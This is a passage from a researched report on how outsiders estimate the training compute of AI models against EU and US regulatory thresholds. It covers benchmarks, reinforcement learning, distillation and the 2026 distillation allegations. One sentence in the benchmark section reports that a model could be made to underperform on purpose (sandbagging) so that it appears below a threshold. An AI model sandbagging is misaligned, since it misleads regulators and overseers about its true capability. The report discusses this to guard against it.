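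When a benchmark score is close to 100%, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in compute. With the slope from Mertens and colleagues, going from 50% to 52% takes 1.3 times as much compute, while going from 95% to 97% takes 4.7 times as much. At 100%, the formula gives no finite estimate. Scores close to what a model would get by guessing are just as uninformative.

Scores on some tests level off below 100% because the tests contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that 43% of the problems in the easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version had errors. For its capability index, Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest achievable score as 1. An analyst who skips this step will treat a model that already has the highest achievable score as if it could still score much higher.

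#### Tuning to the test

A developer can raise a score with little compute by training on similar questions, and the test questions may also end up in the training data. Either makes the model appear to have used more compute than it did. The problem is probably getting worse, as commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* pointed out, because old test questions spread across the internet and newer developers have more reason to optimise for them. Taking the median across several tests protects against one leaked test, but not against a developer that targets all the popular ones.

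Specialisation has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their general ability predicted, and worse on a benchmark about recognising locations in images, while Google's did the reverse. The choice of benchmarks could therefore change which company's model appears to have taken more compute. The efficiency gap that Mertens and colleagues measured between models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

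Estimates can also be too low. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could deliberately make a model underperform (known as sandbagging). A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model is below the threshold, especially if its developer would benefit from that conclusion.

#### Reasoning at answer time

A model can score higher by reasoning at length before answering, which uses more compute per question rather than more training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks with reasoning switched on and 41 with it off, so its scores would give two different estimates of training compute for the same model.

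GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are a more extreme case. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 on their capability scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. If the two models were equally efficient, the 0.56 gap would mean GPT-5 used about 28 times as much training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that concluded that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI therefore doesn't estimate the compute of reasoning models such as o1 and o3 from their scores. It lists them as probably above 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI likely built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Switching reasoning off, where the developer allows it, makes the comparison with non-reasoning models fairer, but the extra post-training still affects the scores.

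#### Circular evidence

A compute estimate derived from benchmark scores can't serve as evidence about how compute relates to scores. If an analyst estimates GPT-4o's compute by assuming that it was as efficient as Llama 3, anyone who uses that estimate to measure GPT-4o's efficiency will only recover the assumption. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such estimates from studies of compute and benchmarks, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

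Using these estimates for other questions can be reasonable. Epoch AI included 11 of them in a study of how fast training compute was growing in China and elsewhere, and reported that they did not noticeably change the result. But anyone fitting a new curve should check where each compute figure came from. The top-scoring model in the study by Mertens and colleagues is GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI has not published a parameter or token count, so its compute figure must be an estimate.

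### Testing a declared figure against scores

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use the link between compute and performance to find outliers. If a model did unusually well for its declared compute, the regulator would investigate. They also suggest spot checks on models declared to be clearly below the threshold.

Models from honest developers can be outliers too. In Epoch AI's tests, the estimate from benchmark scores was 4.6 times the actual compute for DeepSeek-V2 and 3.2 times for the middle Llama 3 model. A regulator that investigated every model whose estimate was at least three times its declared compute would have flagged both.

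The spread that Mertens and colleagues found gives a rough idea of how often the test would work. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a cut-off at 6.4 times the declared compute would flag one honest model in ten. With that cut-off, the test would catch a developer that used 2×10^25 FLOP and declared 9×10^24 only about 23% of the time, and a tenfold understatement about 62% of the time. Using several benchmarks and comparing only recent models should improve these odds, but the understatements that matter most near a threshold would still be hard to detect.

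An outlier has many possible innocent explanations:

- the developer found better algorithms or data, or simply released the model later than the ones on the curve;
- the model learned from the outputs of a stronger one;
- the score reflects long reasoning at answer time;
- the developer tuned the model to the tests, or the questions leaked into its training data;
- the declared figure is accurate but covers only pre-training.

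A regulator can easily check some of the other explanations for an outlier. It can run the model on unpublished questions, compare its scores with reasoning on and off, and ask which training stages the declared figure includes. If the model still stands out, the next step is to request the data for an operation count and a hardware count. The Commission can request this data, so it may find a weak signal worth following up. A journalist or researcher who can't demand records has much less to gain from the test, and shouldn't present an outlier as evidence that a developer misreported its compute.

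Even if the declared figure is correct, the Commission could consider designating an outlier that matches the most advanced models.

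## Adding post-training and reinforcement learning

An operation count of pre-training leaves out post-training, which the legal total includes. For most models up to 2024, post-training used so little compute that an analyst could ignore it, but reinforcement learning has made it large enough in some models to determine whether the total crosses a threshold.

### How small post-training used to be

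Supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of good answers, costs as much per token as pre-training but uses far fewer tokens. Meta reported about 9,000 fine-tuning steps for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues assumed 16,000 examples per step and 1,000 tokens per example, which makes 144 billion tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.44×10^11) ≈ 3.5×10^23 FLOP

By this estimate, fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The estimate is based on a guess that each fine-tuning step used as many examples as a pre-training step. Fine-tuning steps often use fewer, so the true share may have been lower.

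Preference tuning took even less compute. It shows the model pairs of better and worse answers and trains it to favour the better ones. The Allen Institute for AI used about 150 million tokens of such pairs for Tülu 405B, an open model built on Llama. Training took 6N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, and running the untuned model on the same answers for comparison took another 2N. Excluding the compute used to generate the answers, Erben and colleagues put the total at about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the underlying Llama model. Tülu's average test score still rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

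### The token formula for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer therefore pays for each answer twice. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or 2N operations, and training on it takes the usual 6N. If G is the number of generated tokens and T the number the model trains on, then

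C ≈ 2 × N × G + 6 × N × T

If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, the compute comes to 8N operations per token, the figure that *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, that is 4×10^11 operations per token. A trillion tokens would require 4×10^23 FLOP, and reaching 10^25 FLOP through reinforcement learning alone would require 25 trillion tokens.

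Developers often discard answers, for example when every answer to a question is right and comparing them provides no training signal. Because the Commission counts discarded samples, discarding them raises the counted compute per token trained on.

| Share of generated tokens used in training | Operations per token trained on | Training tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP at 50 billion active parameters |
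|---|---|---|
| All | 8N | 25 trillion |
| Half | 10N | 20 trillion |
| One in ten | 26N | 7.7 trillion |

Some training methods also run a frozen copy of the model over each answer, to keep the model being trained from drifting too far from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts another 2N for this, which brings the compute to 10N per token even when no answers are discarded.

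Developers rarely publish G, but a technical report may give enough detail to calculate it. For example, if a run has 10,000 steps, each with 512 questions and 16 answers per question, and the average answer is 20,000 tokens long, the model generates about 1.6 trillion tokens. With 50 billion active parameters and 8N FLOP per token, that takes 6.6×10^23 FLOP. Answer length needs the most care because it tends to grow as a model learns to reason for longer, so an average from early in the run would be too low.

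If Mistral Large 4's pre-training used 17 trillion tokens, or about 5.3×10^24 FLOP, then by this formula reinforcement learning would have to cover another 11 trillion tokens to bring the total to the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### Why chip-hours overstate reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. When a model writes an answer, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chip has to read the active parameters from memory again for each one.

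An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second and read roughly 3 trillion bytes a second. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token. When the chip generates a single answer, it has to read the parameters again for each token, which limits it to about 3×10^12 operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak. Generating many answers at once raises that figure because the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them. But each answer needs its own memory, and chips can sit idle while the longest answers finish or a test program runs.

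Generation can thus take up most of the chip time while contributing a minority of the operations. Suppose training runs at 40% utilisation and generation at 5%. With 8N operations per token, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but 73% of the chip time, and utilisation over the whole run is about 15%.

The Italian company Engineering Group trained a small model, EngGPT2, on A100s and published accounts for each training stage to show where it stood under the AI Act. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports average utilisation of 21% in pre-training, 14% when training on long texts and 8% in a later stage on curated data. Utilisation in post-training was well below 10%, which the paper attributes to token-by-token generation, frequent synchronisation, evaluation steps and small batches. Applying the pre-training rate to the 4,000 chip-hours of post-training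 would have given a compute estimate 2.6 times too high.

Utilization figures for large runs are mostly assumptions. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5 to 20%, but their appendix gives 1 to 10%. The inconsistency suggests that people outside the companies know little about the actual figure. The table shows how the two ranges affect a compute estimate for 10 million H100-hours of reinforcement learning.

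| Assumed utilisation | Estimated compute |
|---|---|
| 40% (a pre-training rate) | 1.4×10^25 FLOP |
| 20% | 7.1×10^24 FLOP |
| 10% | 3.6×10^24 FLOP |
| 5% | 1.8×10^24 FLOP |
| 1% | 3.6×10^23 FLOP |

An analyst who used the pre-training rate would estimate that this stage alone exceeded the European threshold, but any of Denain and Wu's figures would put it below. When a token count is available, it is a much better basis for an estimate.

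### How large the share has become

About 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours went to post-training. For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, Erben and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Erdil that post-training used about 20% of the compute. They add that a year earlier they would probably not have expected such a shift.

If 20% means a share of all operations, R1's post-training took about 8×10^23 FLOP on top of the 3.3×10^24 for pre-training. The total of 4.1×10^24 is well below 10^25. At 8N FLOP per token, 8×10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 2.8 trillion tokens, or 280 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. That is a lot for an early reasoning model, which is a reason to suspect that the 20% is too high.

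#### Grok 4

xAI said that it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The ratio doesn't reveal the share. If reinforcement learning had cost 2% as much as pre-training for Grok 3, a tenfold increase would bring it to 20% of the same pre-training budget. If it had cost 10%, the two would now be equal. It is also unclear whether xAI meant operations or chip time, and the difference could be several-fold.

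Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP in total, making it the largest training run Epoch knew of at the time. It also estimates, by scaling up from what was known about Grok 3, that the run took 246 million H100-hours. Epoch warns that both numbers rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

The two numbers are hard to reconcile. At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would yield 8.8×10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5×10^26 implies 57% utilisation. That would be high for pre-training and is hard to believe for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, unless much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. If half the chip-hours went to pre-training at 40% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be 2.2×10^26. Grok 4 would still be above California's threshold of 10^26 unless average utilisation fell below about 11%. These calculations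 assume that the chip-hour figure is roughly right.

#### Evidence from 2026

The highest published shares of compute spent after the base model's training come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its Composer 2 model starts from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president as saying that only about a quarter of the compute came from the base model. The rest was Cursor's own training. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes this as further pre-training on code-heavy data, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, released in May, the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's share as 85%.

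| Model | Share of total compute after the base model | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 0.6% (final post-training stage only) | Developer's stage-by-stage accounts |
| Llama 3.1 405B | About 1% (supervised fine-tuning only) | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Second-hand outside estimate |
| Composer 2 | About 75% (includes further pre-training) | Statement by the developer |
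| Composer 2.5 | 85% | Newsletter |

Cursor built on another developer's base model and specialises in one kind of task, so its shares of compute are a poor guide to those of a laboratory that trains general models from scratch. They do show that a developer can find it worthwhile to use several times as much compute after pre-training as during it.

Whether Cursor's figure refers to operations or chip time also affects how much training the base model would have needed for Composer 2 to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The base model, Kimi K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If the figure refers to operations, the base model would have needed more than 2.5×10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to 13 trillion training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B and Trinity Large were both trained on more tokens than that. If the figure refers to chip time, and Cursor's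 chips ran at a third of the base run's utilisation, Cursor's training would only have doubled the total, and the base model would have needed 26 trillion tokens.

Post-training's share of total compute ranges from under 1% to 85%, so no standard mark-up on a pre-training estimate is reliable. An analyst can instead calculate how large the share would have to be for a model to reach the threshold. Total compute is pre-training compute divided by one minus the post-training share, so a model pre-trained with 8×10^24 FLOP reaches the European threshold at a share of 20%, and one pre-trained with 5×10^24 FLOP reaches it at 50%. A model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP would need a share of 90%, which is higher than any in the table.

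### The Thomson accounts

In August 2026, Thomson Reuters published one of the most detailed accounts of post-training compute so far, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026). It covers the company's Thomson models, which specialise in legal, tax and journalistic work. The team built the larger one by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 17 billion active parameters, on Nvidia B200 chips. *Thomson* applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage, using a peak speed of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s.

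| Stage | GPU-hours | Stated utilisation | Stated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 36,300 | 85% | 2.5×10^23 FLOP |
| Preference tuning | 1,000 | 66% | 5.4×10^21 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 13,300 | 35% | 3.8×10^22 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 30,800 | 56% | 1.4×10^23 FLOP |
| Models scoring the answers | 6,400 | 35–56% | 2.6×10^22 FLOP |
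| Total | 87,800 | | 4.6×10^23 FLOP |

The layout is a good model for other developers. It lists each training stage separately, includes the chips that scored answers during reinforcement learning, and gives every input to the formula, so a reader who doubts a utilisation figure can substitute another.

There is good reason to doubt them. Large runs usually achieve 20 to 60%, and Chen and colleagues report 85% for continued pre-training. They budgeted 200 billion tokens for this stage, so an operation count gives

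6 × (1.7×10^10) × (2×10^11) ≈ 2.0×10^22 FLOP

This is a twelfth of the stated figure and implies utilisation of about 7%. Attention can't account for the difference, because the training sequences were only 8,192 tokens long. Attention added 4% to the compute for Llama 3.1 405B at about that length, and even in a much narrower model it would add far too little to explain a factor of twelve. To match the stated compute, the model would have had to process about 2.5 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues also did not just count all 397 billion parameters, since that would imply utilisation above 160%.

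They measured utilisation on the smaller Thomson model and applied the results to the larger one, so the error may have started with that measurement. The smaller model has 35 billion parameters. Even if it used all of them for every token and trained on the full 200 billion tokens, its utilisation in this stage would have been 43%, about half the stated 85%. The stated figure may have come from a monitoring tool that reports how much of the time the chips were busy.

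The paper describes an operation count as a cross-check and notes that it should use active parameters, but never gives the result, which would have revealed the problem.

There is no equivalent check for reinforcement learning because the paper doesn't report how many tokens the model generated. Counting them would take some care because, in the legal research tasks, the software resends the whole conversation, including retrieved documents, to the model at every turn. If the software doesn't reuse earlier calculations, each token in a conversation of 20 equal turns goes through an average of 10.5 forward passes, which raises the compute per token from 8N to 27N.

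The total is between 2.5×10^22 and 1.0×10^23 FLOP, using the operation count for continued pre-training and Denain and Wu's widest range of 1 to 20% for reinforcement learning. The published figure is 4 to 18 times higher, which is far outside the 30% error the Commission accepts, although it overstates the model's compute.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP because their chips could not have performed more than 7.1×10^23 FLOP even at full speed. This is a sound upper limit for their own training, but it leaves out the compute used to train the base model, Qwen3.5-397B, which also counts towards the cumulative total. It also leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic documents that made up about a third of the data for continued pre-training. Their conclusion probably still holds, because the base model would have needed the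 equivalent of about 91 trillion training tokens to bring the total to the threshold, two and a half times the 36 trillion disclosed for Qwen3.

### Successive versions of one model

Developers now update their models every few months, often without repeating the pre-training. The Commission adds the compute used for these updates to the model's total, so a model can pass the threshold long after its first release.

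How fast the total grows depends on whether the developer starts each update from the latest version or goes back to the base model and post-trains it again. In the example below, pre-training took 6×10^24 FLOP, and the last two columns give the compute that went into each version's parameters.

| Version | New compute | Each version continues from the last | Each version restarts from the base |
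|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0×10^24 | 7.0×10^24 | 7.0×10^24 |
| Second | 1.5×10^24 | 8.5×10^24 | 7.5×10^24 |
| Third | 2.0×10^24 | 1.05×10^25 | 8.0×10^24 |

The third version is above the European threshold in one case and below it in the other, although each update uses the same amount of compute in both cases. A regulator might argue that the compute for all the updates should be added together even in the second case, because they all develop the same model. The developer could answer that the earlier versions contributed nothing to the third version's parameters.

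Cursor's models show how hard it is to tell whether a developer restarted from the base model or continued from its previous version. *Model Drop* describes Composer 2.5 as built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (saved set of parameters) as Composer 2, which suggests a restart but doesn't prove one. If both published shares refer to operations, Cursor's own training accounts for 3 times the base model's compute in Composer 2 and 5.7 times in Composer 2.5. The new training for Composer 2.5 therefore used 5.7 times the base model's compute if Cursor restarted, but only 2.7 times if it continued from Composer 2.

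When a model's weights are open, an analyst can compare its parameters directly with those of another version, and close similarity is strong evidence that one descends from the other. Analysts have less evidence for closed models. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates, particularly to OpenAI's models, make it hard to distinguish a new model from a modified one. A new name or version number doesn't show which it is. An unchanged price and speed suggest the same base model, but a developer could train a new model of the same size. A later knowledge cut-off could come from a new pre-training run or from continued training of the old model.

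Published figures for one version of a model may not apply to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure across successive releases, gives a developer no credit for naming the hardware it generally uses if it doesn't say what it used for the specific model. An analyst should be just as strict about compute figures and check whether a number for an update includes the base model. Denain and Wu count a shared base only once, which is right for adding up a company's spending, but for the legal total, the base model's full compute counts toward each version built on it.

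If the base model's pre-training alone exceeded 10^25 FLOP, every later version built on it does too, so the history of updates doesn't matter. If pre-training used less, further training can make an old estimate out of date even when the developer hasn't visibly launched a larger model. A developer that ran reinforcement learning on 2,000 H100s for a year at 10% utilisation would add about 6×10^24 FLOP.

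## Distillation, synthetic data and reused models

Some of a model's ability can come from compute that went into a different model. Erben and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute when a student model learns from a teacher: training the teacher, running it to produce output, and training the student on that output. Training the student counts toward the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, but training the teacher doesn't. Running the teacher generally counts if the output stays private, and outsiders can easily miss this compute.

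### Four ways to reuse a model

In classic distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full output probabilities. For each token of a text, the teacher gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the student learns to reproduce the whole list. The developer needs the teacher's weights or an interface that returns all the probabilities, so the teacher is usually its own model or an open-weight one. If the teacher processes all the student's training text, the compute is

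C ≈ 6 × N(student) × D + 2 × N(teacher) × D

Running a teacher with more than three times the student's active parameters takes more compute than training the student. The European Commission has no specific rule for the teacher's forward passes, but they contribute to the student's capabilities, so they probably count under its general rule. Erben and colleagues would also count them.

Training on text that a teacher model generated requires only the text, so the teacher can be a competitor's closed model. Generating G tokens, including any the developer discards, adds 2 × N(teacher) × G FLOP.

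A developer can also start from existing weights, in which case all the compute used to produce them counts toward the new model's total. Suppose a developer wants to make a small model from a large one trained with 5×10^25 FLOP. If it deletes most of the large model's parameters and retrains the rest, the small model's total includes that 5×10^25 FLOP. If it instead trains a new model on the large model's outputs, the count starts from zero, although the two small models may be equally capable.

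Merging combines the parameters of several models, usually by averaging them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6×10^24 FLOP, trains three copies of it on different data with another 1.5×10^24 FLOP each, and averages the results. Counting the base once, the merged model took 1.05×10^25 FLOP, although each copy took only 7.5×10^24 including the base. Averaging snapshots from a single run adds almost no compute, because the total for the later snapshots already includes the compute used to produce the earlier ones.

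| Method | Compute to add to the student's own training | What an outsider may see |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output probabilities | 2 × N(teacher) per token processed | A statement by the developer, or a vocabulary identical to the teacher's |
| Text the teacher wrote | 2 × N(teacher) per token generated, if the data is private | A statement by the developer, or answers that copy the teacher's phrasing or name |
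| Existing weights | All the compute behind those weights | For open weights, the same dimensions and very similar parameters |
| Merging | The shared base once, plus each copy's further training | For open weights, parameters that equal an average of known models |

Distillation leaves much weaker traces than reused weights do. Developers often reuse a vocabulary for convenience, and a model may give another model's name as its own because its web data contained that model's conversations. The public summary of training data is a better source, since the Commission's template includes questions about synthetic data and the models that generated it. If a developer merges models it never released, the result looks like any other model of that size.

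### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and named a much larger model, Behemoth, as its teacher. Behemoth was still in training at the time, and Meta has not released it. By Meta's figures, Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion training tokens, while Behemoth has 288 billion and about 30 trillion:

Maverick: 6 × (1.7×10^10) × (2.2×10^13) ≈ 2.2×10^24 FLOP

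Behemoth: 6 × (2.88×10^11) × (3×10^13) ≈ 5.2×10^25 FLOP

Maverick's own pre-training took less than a quarter of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, while its teacher's comes to about five times the threshold. Because the teacher's training doesn't count toward Maverick's total, the usual conclusion is that Maverick is well below the threshold.

That conclusion leaves out the compute for running Behemoth. Running Behemoth on all 22 trillion of Maverick's training tokens would have taken 1.3×10^25 FLOP, enough to put Maverick above the threshold without counting any of Behemoth's training compute. Meta described a method called codistillation that needed less compute. For most of the data, Meta took the probabilities from passes that Behemoth was already making in its own training, and it ran Behemoth separately only for additional data.

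The shared passes seem to fall under the exclusion for training a teacher. If the separate passes covered just under half of Maverick's tokens, they took at most 6.3×10^24 FLOP, which brings the total before post-training to about 8.6×10^24 FLOP. Maverick is therefore probably below the threshold, but possibly by much less than its own pre-training compute suggests. Maverick would be above the threshold if a regulator treated the shared passes as generating data for it, a question the guidelines don't address.

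### When hidden generation decides the result

The compute used to generate training text can push a model over the threshold without changing anything an outsider can see. For example, a developer might train a student model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, some of them written by a private teacher model with 200 billion active parameters.

| Tokens the teacher writes | Compute for writing | Total with the student's training |
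|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.7×10^24 FLOP |
| 10 trillion | 4.0×10^24 FLOP | 6.7×10^24 FLOP |
| 20 trillion | 8.0×10^24 FLOP | 1.07×10^25 FLOP |

An analyst who knows the student's size and token count gets 2.7×10^24 FLOP in every case. Total compute, including the teacher's generation, passes 10^25 FLOP once the teacher has generated a little over 18 trillion tokens. That is more than the student's whole training set, but developers often discard much of what they generate. If this developer keeps a tenth, only about 1.8 trillion of those tokens end up in the student's training set, or 12% of it.

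A teacher model that rewrites web pages also has to process the original pages, which takes roughly as much compute per token as writing the new versions. If the originals and rewrites are equally long, processing the originals and writing 10 trillion new tokens takes 8×10^24 FLOP, which also brings the total to 1.07×10^25 FLOP.

An outsider is more likely to detect the generation of synthetic data from hardware use. At 10% utilisation, 8×10^24 FLOP would take about 22 million H100-hours, or 10,000 chips for three months. Training the student at 40% utilisation would take the same chips about eight days. An outsider who knew that the cluster had been busy for three months would have reason to suspect that it was used for more than training the student, but serving customers would explain the extra time equally well.

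The developer's token logs would settle the question. A regulator should ask how many tokens the teacher model processed and generated, how large the model was, and whether the resulting data is public.

### Outputs bought from a closed model

A provider that buys text from another company's closed model knows how many tokens it paid for but not how large the model is. Erben and colleagues note that the provider can't estimate the compute from hardware either, because the chips belong to someone else. Their example is UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed.

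The Commission's rule on private synthetic data has no exception for text generated on another company's chips. A provider can still calculate a safe limit by assuming an implausibly large teacher model. If its own training took 8×10^24 FLOP and it assumes the teacher has a trillion active parameters, each purchased token takes 2×10^12 FLOP, and the total stays below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for fewer than a trillion tokens. The token count has to include tokens the teacher read and any hidden reasoning.

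Few providers are likely to buy that much generated text, because of its price. At Mistral Large 4's size and output price, 10^24 FLOP of text generation would produce about 9.6 trillion tokens and cost $20 million. Erben and colleagues cite $7 million for 10^25 FLOP of training, and at that rate 10^24 FLOP would cost about $0.7 million. Data that a provider generates itself is therefore much more likely to affect its threshold status than text it buys.

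### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April.

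The alleged volumes then grew. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) puts that report's count for Alibaba at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The June letter covers an overlapping period, so the two figures shouldn't be added.

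The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published a joint advisory on the subject in September with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It alleges that six Chinese AI companies targeted models from several US developers, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. MeriTalk reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

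The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories accused in February had responded before it published. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. SenseTime is one of the seven laboratories that Anthropic named in September.

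Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, since it competes with these companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for the chip export controls it supports. It says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details are more specific than anything an outsider could learn from the student models, but outsiders can't check them without the logs.

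Even accurate logs wouldn't show how much of the generated text a laboratory trained on. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and that Alibaba also used Claude to build training infrastructure. Laboratories can also buy saved conversations from resellers, which would not appear under their own accounts.

#### What the volumes amount to in FLOP

To convert exchanges into compute, an analyst has to assume how many tokens each one contained and how large the Claude models are, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The low case below assumes 1,000 tokens per exchange and 200 billion active parameters, which gives 4×10^14 FLOP per exchange. The high case assumes 10,000 tokens and 500 billion active parameters, which gives 10^16 FLOP. The MiniMax figure comes from Anthropic's February post and the others from Infobae.

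| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million, May to July | 6.0×10^22 FLOP | 1.5×10^24 FLOP |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million, May to July | 9.2×10^21 FLOP | 2.3×10^23 FLOP |
| MiniMax | 13 million, reported in February | 5.2×10^21 FLOP | 1.3×10^23 FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 4.8×10^21 FLOP | 1.2×10^23 FLOP |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million, June and July | 1.4×10^21 FLOP | 3.4×10^22 FLOP |

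In the low case, the compute for even Alibaba's exchanges is 0.6% of the European threshold. In the high case it is 15%, but Infobae reports that the material went into three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, so each generation's share could be smaller. Training on the text adds little compute. A student model with 17 billion active parameters would need 1.5×10^23 FLOP to train once on all 1.5 trillion tokens in the high case.

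The low case is probably closer for ordinary questions. The advisory alleges that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and a few billion tokens over a few million exchanges would average about 1,000 tokens per exchange. Coding sessions can be far longer because the model may read many files before it answers. Alibaba's exchanges would have to average about 66,000 tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP with a 500-billion-parameter teacher.

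A small amount of compute can still add a lot of capability. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%. The fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the model's original training. The gain was on one narrow test, so it is weak evidence of how much a general model would improve. The alleged volumes also don't show how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from Claude.

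Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi models. If so, an analyst who estimated Kimi's training compute from benchmarks run through Moonshot's service could have been measuring Claude. Downloading the open weights and running them independently avoids the problem.

### Should the teacher's training count?

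One reason to count the teacher model's compute is that a student's own compute can badly understate what the student can do. Some of Maverick's ability presumably comes from the 5.2×10^25 FLOP used to train Behemoth. Excluding the teacher's compute also gives developers a reason to keep their largest model private and release only its students. The broad wording of recital 111 arguably supports a wider count too.

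Double counting is a weaker objection to including a teacher's training compute than it seems, because the threshold applies to each model separately. If a developer distilled five students from Behemoth, counting its training for each would attribute a total of 2.6×10^26 FLOP to operations that the chips performed only once. The Commission already accepts the same result for reused weights, where five models built on one base each carry the base's full compute.

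The harder problem is deciding how much of the teacher's compute to assign to each student. A student that starts from existing weights inherits all of them, but one trained on a teacher's answers may learn a great deal or almost nothing. If the teacher's training compute counted in full, a tiny model trained on a thousand answers from a frontier model would exceed the threshold. Counting only a share would require measuring what the student learned, and Erben and colleagues say there is no reliable way to convert a capability gain into a share of another model's compute.

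Maverick, for example, would cross 10^25 FLOP if the rule assigned it about 15% of Behemoth's training compute, not counting the compute for running Behemoth. A regulator would have no way to measure whether the right share was 5% or 50%.

There are also practical difficulties. A provider that used UltraFeedback would need to know the training compute of 17 models, and developers keep many of those figures secret. Those models may themselves have learned from other models, and almost any recent web dataset contains model-generated text.

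The distillation clause in New York's 2025 bill instead counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. This removes the need to divide up the teacher's operations, but the law then has to define how much learning from a teacher is enough for the clause to apply. The clause also depends on knowing which model was the teacher, which is hard to prove when the developer denies it.

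Under the Commission's exclusion, a provider can at least calculate the figure from its own records. An outsider who finds good evidence of a powerful teacher model can use it to support designating the student as posing systemic risk, but shouldn't add the teacher's training compute to the student's total.

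## How accurate outside estimates have been

Outside estimates of training compute are fairly accurate when a developer publishes the inputs. Otherwise, their accuracy is mostly unknown, because developers that withhold the inputs have rarely later published figures that would test the estimates. Agreement between two methods doesn't establish that an estimate is accurate, since both can be wrong in the same direction, and nobody seems to have tested the error bands on the best-known estimates.

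### How closely the two counts agree

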